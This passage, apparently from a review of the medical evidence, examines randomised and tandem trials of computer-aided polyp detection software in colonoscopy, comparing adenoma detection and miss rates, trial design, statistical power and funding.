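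Most of the additional adenomas measured 5 mm or less. Endoscopists found 185 adenomas of this size with the software and 102 without it. They also found more of the larger ones, 77 compared with 58, but that difference could be due to chance. They found 114 hyperplastic polyps, a common and mostly harmless type, with the software and 52 without it.

The control arm's low ADR left it unclear whether the software would help endoscopists who already found adenomas in far more of their patients. *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial* (Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues, 2020) tested GI Genius with six such endoscopists at three Italian centres. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 screening colonoscopies. The 685 patients came for screening or follow-up of earlier polyps (46%), after a positive stool test (30%) or because of symptoms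 (24%).

The investigators had expected an ADR of about 35% in both arms, and had planned the trial primarily to show that the software didn't make detection much worse. ADR was 54.8% with GI Genius and 40.4% without it, and was higher with the software in all three groups of patients. APC was 1.07 with the software and 0.71 without it.

The two arms were almost equal in size, but the assisted arm had 48 more patients with an adenoma or cancer. It had 24 more patients whose largest growth was 5 mm or less, 16 more whose largest was 6 to 9 mm, and 8 more whose largest was 10 mm or more. The software therefore seems to have helped with more than the smallest adenomas, although the difference of 8 could easily be due to chance. The number of patients with advanced adenomas was nearly the same (35 with the software and 33 without).

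Some of the 14-point gain was probably luck. Endoscopists found cancer in ten patients in the assisted arm and three in the control arm. Experienced endoscopists rarely miss a cancer, so the assisted arm may have contained more disease. Later trials of the same product found smaller gains. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled seven of them and found a relative increase in ADR of 12%, compared with the 30% that Repici and colleagues found after adjusting for age, sex and the reason for the colonoscopy.

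Repici and colleagues acknowledge that their endoscopists knew which patients had assistance. They note that the control arm's ADR was higher than the 35% previously recorded at one of the centres, which makes it unlikely that endoscopists were careless when the software was off. The endoscopists could still have tried harder when it was on, because taking part in a trial could have raised performance in both arms, but more in one than the other.

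### A trial with a sham system

The Sichuan group addressed this problem with a double-blind trial, CADe-DB, at a branch of the same hospital between September 2018 and January 2019. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported it in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*. They assigned patients to colonoscopy with either the real detection system or a sham one. The system's output appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported the alerts. Neither the endoscopist nor the patient knew which system was running.

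The adenoma detection rate was 34% with the real system (165 of 484 patients) and 28% with the sham (132 of 478). If the blinding held, endoscopists didn't know when they had the real system, so trying harder with it can't explain the gain. The mere presence of an observer can't explain it either, because both arms had one.

The blinding depended on how convincing the sham was, since an endoscopist repeatedly told to look at empty folds might have guessed which system was running. Pointless alerts could also have distracted endoscopists in the sham arm and made the real system look better by comparison. There is no sign of this in the sham arm's ADR of 28%, which was well above the control rate in the group's first trial. The trial also tested spoken prompts from an observer instead of boxes on the endoscopist's screen. The observer could ignore a box that flashed up briefly, whereas the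 endoscopist would still have been distracted by it.

The best open trial to compare it with is the one by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The single-monitor trial*, because the same group ran both trials in overlapping months with software from Wision AI. The 11 endoscopists in the open trial saw the boxes on the main monitor and knew which arm each patient was in.

| Trial in Sichuan | Patients analysed | ADR without | ADR with | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
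|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, open, two monitors | 1,058 | 20.3% | 29.1% | 1.61 (1.21–2.14) |
| Liu and colleagues, open, one monitor | 790 | 20.9% | 29.0% | 1.55 (1.12–2.14) |
| Wang and colleagues, blinded, sham control | 962 | 27.6% | 34.1% | 1.36 (1.03–1.79) |

The blinded trial found a gain of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 8.1 in Liu and colleagues' open trial. The difference suggests that about a fifth of the gain in the open trial came from endoscopists knowing that they had help, though the confidence intervals overlap so much that the true share could be zero or well over a fifth. The blinded trial's lower confidence limit of 1.03 is also compatible with a very small benefit, but the trial is still the most convincing evidence that the software itself improves detection.

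In the trial by Liu and colleagues, staff recorded whether the software had marked each polyp in the assisted arm before the endoscopist noticed it. The software marked 73 adenomas first, and the endoscopist noticed the other 115 first or at the same moment. Endoscopists in the control arm found 116 adenomas in almost the same number of patients. The assisted arm therefore had 72 more adenomas, nearly the same as the number that the software marked first, and endoscopists seem to have found about as many adenomas on their own in both arms.

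The match is less conclusive than it looks, because the endoscopists themselves judged whether they or the software had seen each polyp first. They may also have been about to notice some of the 73 polyps without help. If so, they searched somewhat better with the software on, and part of the gain came from extra effort.

The 73 adenomas had an average size of 3.8 mm, and 49% of them were at the edge of the picture. The polyps that endoscopists in the sham-controlled trial missed until the system marked them were also generally small, flat, the same colour as their surroundings, and at the edge of the view or partly behind a fold. Endoscopists in the Japanese gaze-tracking trial neglected these same places until a tone reminded them to look.

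### Larger trials and more ordinary hospitals

The Sichuan trials took place in one hospital system, and Repici and colleagues used only experts. Later investigators wanted to know whether assistance would also increase detection with a more typical mix of staff and patients. In *Effect of real-time computer-aided detection of colorectal adenoma in routine colonoscopy* (2023), Karsenti and colleagues tested GI Genius on 2,015 patients at a non-academic clinic on the edge of Paris. Healio (2023) reports that the software increased ADR, APC and the share of patients with any polyp. However, one clinic can't represent all routine practice, and *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial in seven European and Canadian hospitals, found practically the same ADR with and without a detection system.

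Seager, Sharp and colleagues (2024) report the largest British trial, COLO-DETECT, in *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius artificial intelligence endoscopy*. They randomised 2,032 patients at 12 National Health Service hospitals in England between March 2021 and April 2023. About 61% had come for bowel cancer screening, and the rest had symptoms or needed follow-up because of their own or their family's history. A web-based program assigned each patient immediately before the colonoscopy, making it difficult to steer promising patients into one arm. In the Italian trial, the endoscopists randomised patients themselves from a list of random numbers.

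Endoscopists found an average of 1.56 adenomas per procedure with GI Genius and 1.21 without it. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 56.6% with GI Genius and 48.4% without it, a gain of 8.3 percentage points after rounding (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 12.7). The number of adenomas varied more between patients in the assisted arm, so a few patients with many adenomas may have raised the average. They can't have caused the rise in ADR, because each patient counts only once in that rate. MDedge reports that the gain was especially large for small, flat polyps and sessile serrated lesions.

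COLO-DETECT is stronger evidence for routine use than the Italian trial. It had three times as many patients, and Seager and colleagues analysed them in their assigned arms. Its endoscopists also already had a high ADR, so the software's benefit isn't limited to places where detection is poor. Neither trial blinded the endoscopists.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a trial at six referral centres in Hong Kong and mainland China, also found a higher ADR with assistance. The software, Eagle-Eye, showed its alerts on the main monitor. The trial focused on people aged 45 to 75 without symptoms, who entered through either direct colonoscopy screening or a stool test. The finding matters because healthy people invited for screening are the largest group that could benefit.

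Shaukat and colleagues chose adenomas per colonoscopy instead of adenoma detection rate as the main outcome of their 2022 trial, and it was higher with the software. In an interview with MDedge, Shaukat compares CADe to a spellchecker because the user can ignore it. She adds that trials often don't record what endoscopists thought of the tool while using it, which could help explain why results differ.

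The most detailed recent trial is EAGLE, published in 2026 by Kader, Hassan and colleagues as *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*. It tested CADDIE, a system that sends the video over the internet to a remote computer, which returns the boxes. The network delay averaged 59 milliseconds, and the system hides the boxes if the delay grows too long. The trial ran at eight centres in Italy, Poland, Germany and Spain. APC was 0.82 with the software and 0.62 without it, and ADR was 43.2% with it and 35.9% without it.

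EAGLE stands out because endoscopists using the CADDIE software also detected about twice as many adenomas of 10 mm or more (0.09 per colonoscopy compared with 0.04) and about three times as many sessile serrated lesions. CADDIE's developers had deliberately included more large polyps and sessile serrated lesions in its training data, where together they made up about 20% of the polyps. That may explain the result, but the numbers are small. The confidence interval for the ratio of large adenomas runs from 1.03 to 3.62, so the true increase could be close to nothing. The increase in serrated lesions started from a low base, as endoscopists in the control arm found 11 in 424 patients. At most 2.6% of those patients had one detected, less than half the 6% that the American quality standards expect.

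Kader and colleagues also left 132 of the 973 randomised patients out of the analysis, for reasons that included poor bowel preparation, a withdrawal shorter than 6 minutes and endoscopists who completed fewer than ten cases. The exclusions were balanced between the arms, so they probably didn't create the difference. But they mean the result applies to well-prepared bowels and withdrawals of at least 6 minutes, by endoscopists whose ADR was already at least 25%.

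A smaller multicentre trial, *Evaluation efficacy and accuracy of a real-time computer-aided polyp detection system*, measured sensitivity for polyps. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Polyp Detection and Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that the trial included 390 patients aged 40 to 75, and that sensitivity was 95.8% with the software and 77.5% without it. These figures aren't comparable with an ADR because they depend on a judgement about which polyps were present, which a single examination can't establish.

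### Harmless polyps

Finding more adenomas usually means removing more harmless tissue as well, although trial reports can make this hard to see. In Kader and colleagues' trial of CADDIE, endoscopists removed 700 growths with the software and 517 without it. Of these, 323 and 241 were not clinically relevant, or 77 and 57 per 100 patients. They conclude that CADDIE didn't increase unnecessary removals because the share of removed growths that were clinically relevant was similar, at 53.9% with the software and 53.4% without it.

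Repici and colleagues also calculated the share of patients with only harmless growths among those who had something removed, a group that grows as detection rises. This share was slightly lower with GI Genius than without it (26.0% compared with 28.8%). Among all patients, the share was slightly higher with GI Genius (19.9% compared with 16.6%). Neither difference was statistically significant, so this trial provides no good evidence of a change.

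The increase was much larger in Liu and colleagues' trial, where endoscopists removed 222 hyperplastic or inflammatory polyps with the software and 87 without it. They removed 135 more of these harmless polyps with the software and found 72 more adenomas. Shaukat and colleagues found more adenomas without an increase in removals of harmless growths, according to MDedge. The number of unnecessary removals probably depends on how readily endoscopists remove anything the software marks. Endoscopists in the first Sichuan trial had to check every alert, while those in the Italian trial could leave tiny, harmless-looking polyps in the rectum.

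### Whether endoscopists just looked for longer

A slower withdrawal gives the endoscopist more time to find adenomas, so a longer search in the assisted arm could by itself increase detection. Total withdrawal time was longer with the software in several trials, by 30 seconds in the first Sichuan trial, 21 seconds in Liu and colleagues' trial and about a minute in EAGLE.

Endoscopists spent most of that time removing the additional polyps. Excluding biopsy time, the difference shrank to about 7 seconds in the first Sichuan trial and 5 seconds in Liu and colleagues' trial, either of which could be due to chance. In EAGLE, procedures in which endoscopists found no polyps averaged 8 minutes in both arms.

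The Italian investigators excluded washing and polyp removal from their timings. Their abstract gives 417 seconds with the software and 435 without it, but a table in the paper gives 7.3 minutes with it and 7.0 without. These look like the same two times with the arms swapped. Whichever version is right, the difference is only about 18 seconds.

Their data also suggest that an 18-second difference in withdrawal time matters little. Each additional minute of withdrawal was associated with a 2% relative increase in the chance of finding an adenoma, after adjustment for the software, age, sex and the reason for the colonoscopy. At that rate, 18 more seconds would raise ADR by less than 1% in relative terms, compared with the 30% increase they attribute to GI Genius. The estimate comes from experts who had to spend at least 6 minutes on every withdrawal, so it may not apply to endoscopists who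 withdraw faster.

Longer searching therefore doesn't explain the gain, but more intense searching might explain part of it, because an endoscopist can concentrate harder for the same 7 minutes. The investigators in the first Sichuan trial treated similar withdrawal times as a sign of similar attention, but that is weak evidence. The sham-controlled trial is a much better test of whether attention explains the gain.

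### Who paid for the trials

Manufacturers supported several of the main trials. Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, funded COLO-DETECT. It also lent the equipment for the Italian trial, which had no other funding, and paid consultancy fees to two of the trial's investigators, Repici and Hassan. Odin Medical, which makes CADDIE, funded EAGLE and helped design it, partly to support an application to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency cleared CADDIE in July 2024.

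Both company-funded trials had safeguards. The statisticians and chief investigators of COLO-DETECT didn't know which arm was which. In EAGLE, an independent research organisation ran the trial and a separate firm analysed the data. Wang and colleagues declared no funding for the sham-controlled trial, which found a gain of 6.5 percentage points, close to the 7.3 in EAGLE and the 8.3 in COLO-DETECT. The Italian trial, which found a much larger gain, used borrowed equipment and had no grant. Four trials are too few to measure the influence of funding, but their results don't suggest that company funding produced the effect.

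A company can influence the evidence in ways that aren't visible in a well-run trial, such as choosing endoscopists likely to use the product well or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The 2026 systematic review raises publication bias as a possible concern. All four of these trials appear in public registries, so anyone can compare a product's registered trials with its published ones and see which results are missing.

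## Randomised trials that found little gain, or none in advanced lesions

Four randomised trials did not repeat the gains seen in Sichuan, Italy and England. In each, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) with computer-aided detection (CADe) was within three percentage points of the rate without it, but all four were too small to rule out a gain of five points. The evidence on advanced adenomas is more discouraging. A trial of more than 3,000 people tested specifically for a gain in detecting advanced growths and found practically none.

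### Four trials with almost no difference

Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy in the community (AI-SEE)*, tested EndoVigilant's software at four community endoscopy centres in the United States. Endoscopists found 0.73 adenomas per colonoscopy (APC) with the software and 0.67 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ADR was slightly lower with the software, at 35.9% compared with 37.2% without it. The abstract gives no confidence interval for the difference in ADR, but the rates and group sizes (769 patients in all) imply one of about −8.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

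The seven endoscopists had ADRs of 25% to 37% before the trial, according to The Hospitalist, so they probably still had many adenomas left to find. With the software, they removed 0.90 polyps per colonoscopy that were neither adenomas nor serrated, compared with 0.51 without it, so they didn't ignore it altogether. Across the 387 assisted patients, that is about 150 extra polyps of this mostly harmless kind, compared with only about 23 extra adenomas. EndoVigilant sponsored the trial, so the funding is no reason to suspect bias against the software.

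The trial in seven European and Canadian hospitals tested Pentax's Discovery system. Patients came for screening, follow-up or symptoms, but none came because of a positive stool test. Each of the 14 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Among the 497 patients analysed, the adenoma detection rate was 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it, a difference of 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.8 to 9.3). Both arms averaged 0.66 adenomas per colonoscopy.

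Endoscopists in that trial did find more sessile serrated lesions with the software, 0.30 per colonoscopy compared with 0.19 without it. This was a secondary outcome that only just reached statistical significance, so the finding needs confirming. An increase is plausible, though, because sessile serrated lesions made up 11% of the lesions that the developers used to train and evaluate the system.

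Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, tested their own system, EndoMind, in private practices, where most German screening colonoscopies take place. Ten endoscopists, who had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, examined 914 patients at five practices, nearly all for screening or follow-up. ADR was 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without it, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (−4.5 to 7.7). APC was 0.58 with the software and 0.57 without it. The investigators had to drop a sixth practice, with 200 patients, because its recordings no longer matched its reports.

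In the German trial, endoscopists found 193 adenomas smaller than 6 mm with the software and 162 without it, but only 66 larger ones with it and 98 without it. The lower count of larger adenomas is odd, because the boxes the software draws on the screen can't hide them. The control arm may have had more large adenomas by chance, or endoscopists may have searched less thoroughly when they had help, as Troya and colleagues feared. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

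The CADLY2 trial tested Fujifilm's CAD EYE in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted detection and optical differentiation of colorectal lesions in Lynch syndrome*, Hüneburg, van Bokhorst and colleagues report on 733 patients at nine specialist centres in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. *An artificial intelligence-assisted system versus white light endoscopy alone for adenoma detection* (2024), a report of an earlier trial, describes people with the syndrome as an ideal group for CADe because their adenomas are small but more likely to look advanced under the microscope. In CADLY2, ADR was 33.8% with CAD EYE and 30.9% without it (odds ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.57), a difference of 2.9 percentage points with an interval of about −3.9 to 9.7.

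### How many patients it takes to see a gain

Suppose that ADR is 40% without the software and really does rise to 45% with it. Investigators usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gain is real. The number of patients needed in each arm is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false-positive results and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.40 and 0.45, the squared sum is 7.84, the term in square brackets is 0.4875 and the divisor is 0.0025, so each arm needs about 1,530 patients. The formula divides by the square of the gain, so halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42.5% would take about 6,100 patients per arm.

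In all four trials, each arm had fewer than a third of 1,530 patients. A true rise from 40% to 45% would produce a significant result only about one time in five with 250 patients per arm, as in the seven-hospital trial, and about one time in three with about 460 per arm, as in the German trial.

The investigators had planned for much larger gains because the first trials had reported them. The seven-hospital team assumed a rise in ADR from 18% to 27%, based on the first Sichuan trial, and Lux and colleagues assumed a rise from 25% to 34%. Both control arms had higher ADRs than assumed, and both gains were far smaller. Even Karsenti and colleagues' French trial, with more than 2,000 patients, found a gain of 3.8 points that was only borderline significant.

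"No significant difference" therefore means only that the data are compatible with no effect. A trial shows that the software is no better only if its confidence interval excludes every worthwhile gain. If the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 points, none of the four trials shows this, because the upper limits of their intervals are 5.5, 7.7, 9.3 and 9.7 points. All four intervals do exclude the 14-point gain that Repici and colleagues found in Italy. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports that the CADLY2 investigators gave the same warning about their own result.

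Two of the teams recalculated how many patients they would have needed. The AI-SEE investigators stopped their trial early when the new estimate came to 6,557 per group, and Lux and colleagues arrived at more than 6,000. Each team based its estimate on the small difference it had observed, so if chance made that difference too small, it also made the estimate too large. The estimates therefore don't prove that the true gain is tiny.

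The average of the four differences in ADR, weighted by precision, is a gain of about 1 percentage point, with an interval of roughly −2.4 to 4.5. This would be good evidence against a 5-point gain if these were the only trials. But they are grouped here because they found little gain, so their average will be too low.

### Non-inferiority in Taiwan

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. The investigators choose a margin in advance, the largest loss they would tolerate. They can claim non-inferiority if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large.

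In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points and planned to test for superiority if the software met it. They chose four Taiwanese hospitals whose ADRs in the national screening programme had averaged between 51% and 71%. The software, aetherAI Endo, sounded an alert and drew a box on a second monitor. Of the 1,356 patients analysed, 64% were having a colonoscopy after a positive faecal immunochemical test (FIT).

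ADR was 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference of 5.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 10.5). The lower limit is far above the non-inferiority margin of −10 points, so the software was non-inferior. The trial didn't show superiority because the interval just includes zero.

Non-inferiority is a weak claim for CADe. The interval extends about 5.3 points on either side of the result, so ADR could have been more than 4 points lower with the software and the trial would still have met its target. A wide margin can make sense for a treatment that is cheaper or safer than the standard one, but CADe is added to standard colonoscopy, and a hospital has little reason to buy it unless it improves detection.

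This trial is not evidence that the software has no effect. Its estimated gain of 5.2 points is close to the 6.5 points in the sham-controlled trial from Sichuan. APC also rose, from 1.20 to 1.41 (difference 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41). The investigators had planned for 740 patients per arm and a gain of 8.4 points, but they had about 680 per arm and found a smaller gain.

When patients were grouped by reason for colonoscopy, ADR was significantly higher with the software only among FIT-positive patients (65.3%, versus 57.4% without it). Subtracting them from the totals leaves 492 other patients, whose ADR was 45.7% with the software and 46.5% without it. These gains of 7.9 and −0.8 percentage points are too imprecise to show that the software helps only after a positive stool test. If it worked equally well in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large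 about one time in eight. Hsu and colleagues rightly call the subgroup analysis exploratory.

Most of the additional adenomas were diminutive. Endoscopists found 0.91 diminutive adenomas per colonoscopy with the software and 0.75 without it, which accounts for about three quarters of the rise in APC. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.26 with the software and 0.24 without it (difference 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.08). The small adenomas still affected when patients would need another colonoscopy. Under American guidelines, 10.4% of the assisted group would be due for one in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the control group.

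*Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colonoscopy and Colorectal Cancer Prevention* (2026) is an editorial with a more positive view of the trial. The share of patients who had harmless growths removed was similar in both arms (4.6% and 4.1%), which, according to the editorial, removes one practical objection to using the software. Also according to the editorial, it remains unknown whether each additional point of ADR prevents a proportionate number of cancers, especially where ADR is already high.

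### Trials that looked for advanced lesions

Because small adenomas alone can raise ADR, Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues (2023) chose advanced neoplasia, meaning an advanced adenoma or an advanced serrated polyp, as the main outcome of a trial in the Spanish screening programme. All 3,213 participants had a positive FIT; 1,610 had colonoscopy with computer assistance and 1,603 without (Healio, 2023). The system was GI Genius, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Computer aided detection does not improve neoplasm detection with colonoscopy*.

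Endoscopists found advanced neoplasia in 34.8% of patients with the software and 34.6% without it (adjusted risk ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.10). Applied to the control rate, that interval runs from a loss of about 2.8 percentage points to a gain of about 3.5. This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a few hundred patients, because it rules out larger gains.

Endoscopists using the software found more flat lesions (0.56 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.47 without it), more adenomas in the proximal colon (0.94 compared with 0.81) and more growths of 5 mm or less. ADR was 64.2% with the software and 62.0% without it, but the difference was not significant. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* (2023) quotes an editorial's conclusion that CADe systems "do not meaningfully improve" detection of polyps of 10 mm or more. Medtronic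 funded the trial.

Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026) addressed almost the same question about the same product in an Italian trial, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*. They analysed 1,009 FIT-positive patients at three centres, where every endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Medtronic lent the equipment. Endoscopists found an advanced adenoma in 21.3% of patients with the software and 20.5% without it, a difference of 0.8 points (−4.3 to 6.1). But ADR rose from 59.8% to 67.6%, a gain of 7.8 points (1.6 to 13.9), and APC rose from 1.34 to 1.82.

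The count of adenomas by size explains how both results can be true:

| Adenomas found in the Italian trial | With GI Genius | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm or less | 675 | 437 | +238 |
| 6–9 mm | 140 | 132 | +8 |
| 10 mm or more | 104 | 106 | −2 |
| All, including a few of unrecorded size | 922 | 675 | +247 |

Of the 247 additional adenomas detected, 238 were in the smallest size group. Endoscopists also removed 60 more growths that were neither adenomas nor serrated lesions.

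On its own, the Italian trial is too small to show that the software can't help with advanced adenomas. Jahn and colleagues estimated from pooled data that endoscopists miss 21% of them. If that rate applied in this trial, a perfect search would have found an advanced adenoma in at most about 26% of patients instead of 20.5%. The trial's confidence interval reaches 26.6%, so its result is consistent with both a perfect search and no improvement.

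By the same rough arithmetic, a perfect search in the Spanish trial would have raised the rate from 34.6% to as much as 44%, but the upper limit of the confidence interval was about 38%. The calculation assumes that endoscopists missed advanced serrated polyps as often as other advanced lesions, and it overstates the possible gain if many patients had several advanced lesions. Even so, the software probably found less than half of the advanced lesions that endoscopists were missing.

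*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Cancer Screening*, the large trial in Hong Kong and mainland China, did find a gain in advanced adenomas. Endoscopists detected them in 6.6% of patients with the software and 4.9% without it. The 1.7-point difference was only just significant, and the Spanish result doesn't exclude a gain that small.

### Why some trials found so little

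Investigators have offered several explanations for these results besides a shortage of patients. The most common is that good endoscopists have little room to improve, so the table orders the trials by control-arm ADR. The intervals for CADLY2, AI-SEE and the Spanish trial are calculated from the published rates and group sizes.

| Trial | System | Patients analysed | ADR without | ADR with | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
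|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADLY2, Lynch syndrome | CAD EYE | 733 | 30.9% | 33.8% | 2.9 (−3.9 to 9.7) |
| German private practices | EndoMind | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |
| AI-SEE, American community centres | EndoVigilant | 769 | 37.2% | 35.9% | −1.3 (−8.1 to 5.5) |
| Seven European and Canadian hospitals | Discovery | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% | 0.7 (−7.8 to 9.3) |
| Taiwan | aetherAI Endo | 1,356 | 53.3% | 58.5% | 5.2 (−0.1 to 10.5) |
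| Italy, FIT-positive | GI Genius | 1,009 | 59.8% | 67.6% | 7.8 (1.6 to 13.9) |
| Spain, FIT-positive | GI Genius | 3,213 | 62.0% | 64.2% | 2.2 (−1.1 to 5.5) |

The gains in the table do not shrink as the control ADR rises, as they should if a high baseline were the main reason for a small gain. The four trials with the lowest control rates had some of the smallest gains, and the trial with the largest gain had a control rate of almost 60%. In COLO-DETECT, the large English trial, the ADR rose by 8.3 percentage points from a baseline of 48.4%, and endoscopists with high detection rates in American veterans' hospitals also improved.

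Some evidence supports the explanation. Lux and colleagues cite a trial of 1,041 patients at a Japanese community hospital in which ADR was 54.5% without the software and 50.7% with it. Wei (2023) reports another trial, at a centre with a high ADR, in which both ADR and APC were lower with assistance. A high baseline might explain the absence of a gain but not a loss, so if the losses were real, chance or distraction must have played some part.

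The APC results are also evidence against a ceiling on ADR as the explanation. APC counts every adenoma, and it was about the same with and without computer-aided detection in the German and seven-hospital trials, so endoscopists there weren't finding extra adenomas that ADR doesn't count.

Lux and colleagues found a gain of 5.9 points for the four endoscopists whose ADR was below 25%, compared with 0.9 points for those with higher rates. But they sorted the endoscopists by their results in the control arm and then measured the gain against those same results. An endoscopist who happened to get control patients with few adenomas would fall into the lower group and then seem to improve, even if the software did nothing. The 5.9-point gain is also uncertain, with an interval from −7.9 to 19.3.

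A related explanation is that careful experts had already seen whatever the software could mark. This fits CADLY2 best, where withdrawal took about 15 minutes on average. Hüneburg told the American Gastroenterological Association that CADe might offer more where examinations are shorter and baseline detection is lower. The German trial counts against this explanation. Its endoscopists had long experience, but they spent a median of only about 6.5 minutes inspecting the bowel, excluding polyp removal, and four of the nine whom the investigators could classify had an ADR below 25%. There should therefore have been adenomas left for the software to find.

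Trials that included both experts and less experienced endoscopists differed on which group gained more. In Taiwan, ADR rose by 10.1 points among endoscopists who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies and by about 3 points among the rest. In the trial in Hong Kong and mainland China, it rose by 9.5 points among experts and 5.4 points among non-experts.

Differences between the products could also matter. Shinozaki and colleagues pooled 48 trials and estimate that ADR rises by 26% in relative terms with Endo-AID, 18% with CAD EYE and 15% with GI Genius. The four trials with almost no difference tested four different systems, three of which are not among these. But EndoMind had performed about as well as GI Genius on the same recorded videos, and CADLY2 found no clear gain with CAD EYE in Lynch syndrome, despite the product's good record elsewhere. The interval in CADLY2 includes an 18% increase,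 so its result may still be consistent with the pooled estimate for CAD EYE.

High-risk patients might gain less because endoscopists search them more carefully, or more because they have more adenomas to find. The Spanish and Italian trials both used GI Genius on FIT-positive patients and had similar ADRs in their control groups, but ADR rose by 2.2 percentage points in Spain and 7.8 in Italy. Chance could explain the gap. If it doesn't, that leaves differences in how endoscopists worked with the detection boxes, because the product, type of patient and baseline ADR were too similar to explain much of it.

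One such difference may be how often endoscopists dismiss boxes that correctly mark polyps. The German trial may offer a way to test this, because the software ran in both arms and Lux and colleagues stored its detections with the recordings in the assisted arm. Reviewers could count the polyps in those videos that the software boxed but the endoscopist did not remove.

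## Two examinations in one patient: trials of the adenoma miss rate

In a tandem trial, each patient has two colonoscopies in a row, so researchers can directly count some of the adenomas the first one missed. In four such trials, endoscopists missed 14% to 20% of adenomas with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 31% to 40% without it. A fifth trial, in Spain, found no reduction in the miss rate. The design exaggerates CADe's effect on misses, but simple arithmetic can correct for part of this.

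### How a tandem trial works

*Reducing adenoma miss rate of colonoscopy assisted by artificial intelligence* (Kamba, Tamai and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at four Japanese sites. A web-based program randomly assigned each patient to have an assisted examination followed by an ordinary one, or the reverse. The endoscopist learned the order just before inserting the colonoscope. After reaching the caecum, the endoscopist spent at least six minutes inspecting the bowel on the way out and removed or biopsied each polyp on finding it, except for white, flat growths of up to 5 mm near the end of the bowel. An assistant recorded the size, shape and position of every polyp. The same endoscopist then reinserted the colonoscope and repeated the examination in the other mode.

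The adenoma miss rate (AMR) is the share of adenomas found only on the second pass. Investigators calculate it separately for each arm, and it describes that arm's first examination, which is assisted in one arm and unassisted in the other.

In all five trials, each patient had one pass with the software on and one with it off, in either order. The same endoscopist did both passes in at least four of the trials.

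A tandem trial needs far fewer patients than a trial of the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Kamba and colleagues assumed that the software would cut the adenoma miss rate from 30% to 15%, and they needed 241 adenomas to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Allowing for 0.75 adenomas per patient and the loss of a tenth of the patients, they had to recruit 358 people. In the hypothetical group of 100 patients described earlier, the same halving of misses raised ADR only from 41.1% to 45.9%. A parallel-group trial would need about 1,640 patients in each arm to detect that rise, roughly nine times as many people in total.

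AMR is also less affected by chance differences in how many adenomas the patients in each arm have. If one arm has more, both the misses and the total go up, and the rate stays about the same. But adenomas in the same patient share the same bowel preparation and endoscopist, so 241 adenomas from a few hundred patients carry less information than 241 independent observations. A calculation that treats them as independent will make the result look more precise than it is.

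### Four trials in which misses fell

The Sichuan group that ran the sham-controlled trial also ran the earliest of these tandem trials. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Lower Adenoma Miss Rate of Computer-Aided Detection-Assisted Colonoscopy*, enrolled 369 patients at a single centre between June and September 2019. Three experienced endoscopists did all the examinations. Results from so few endoscopists at one centre are weak evidence about other clinics, and Kamba and colleagues designed their trial partly to address that. They recruited 32 endoscopists, 10 of whom had done fewer than 5,000 colonoscopies, and tested a prototype, developed by their university and the company LPIXEL, that alerts the endoscopist with a box on the screen and a beep.

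Glissen Brown and colleagues tested Wision AI's EndoScreener at four academic centres in the American trial, CADeT-CS, and reported the results in *Deep Learning Computer-aided Polyp Detection Reduces Adenoma Miss Rate* (2021). Wallace, Sharma and colleagues tested GI Genius at eight centres in Italy, Britain and the United States, and reported the results in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia* (2022). Patients in both trials had come for screening or for follow-up of earlier polyps.

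| Trial | System | Patients analysed | AMR with software | AMR without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | EndoScreener | 369 | 13.9% (20 of 144) | 40.0% (48 of 120) |
| Japan | LPIXEL prototype | 344 | 13.8% (39 of 283) | 36.7% (127 of 346) |
| CADeT-CS, United States | EndoScreener | 223 | 20.1% (34 of 169) | 31.3% (45 of 144) |
| Wallace and colleagues | GI Genius | 230 | 15.5% (38 of 246) | 32.4% (80 of 247) |

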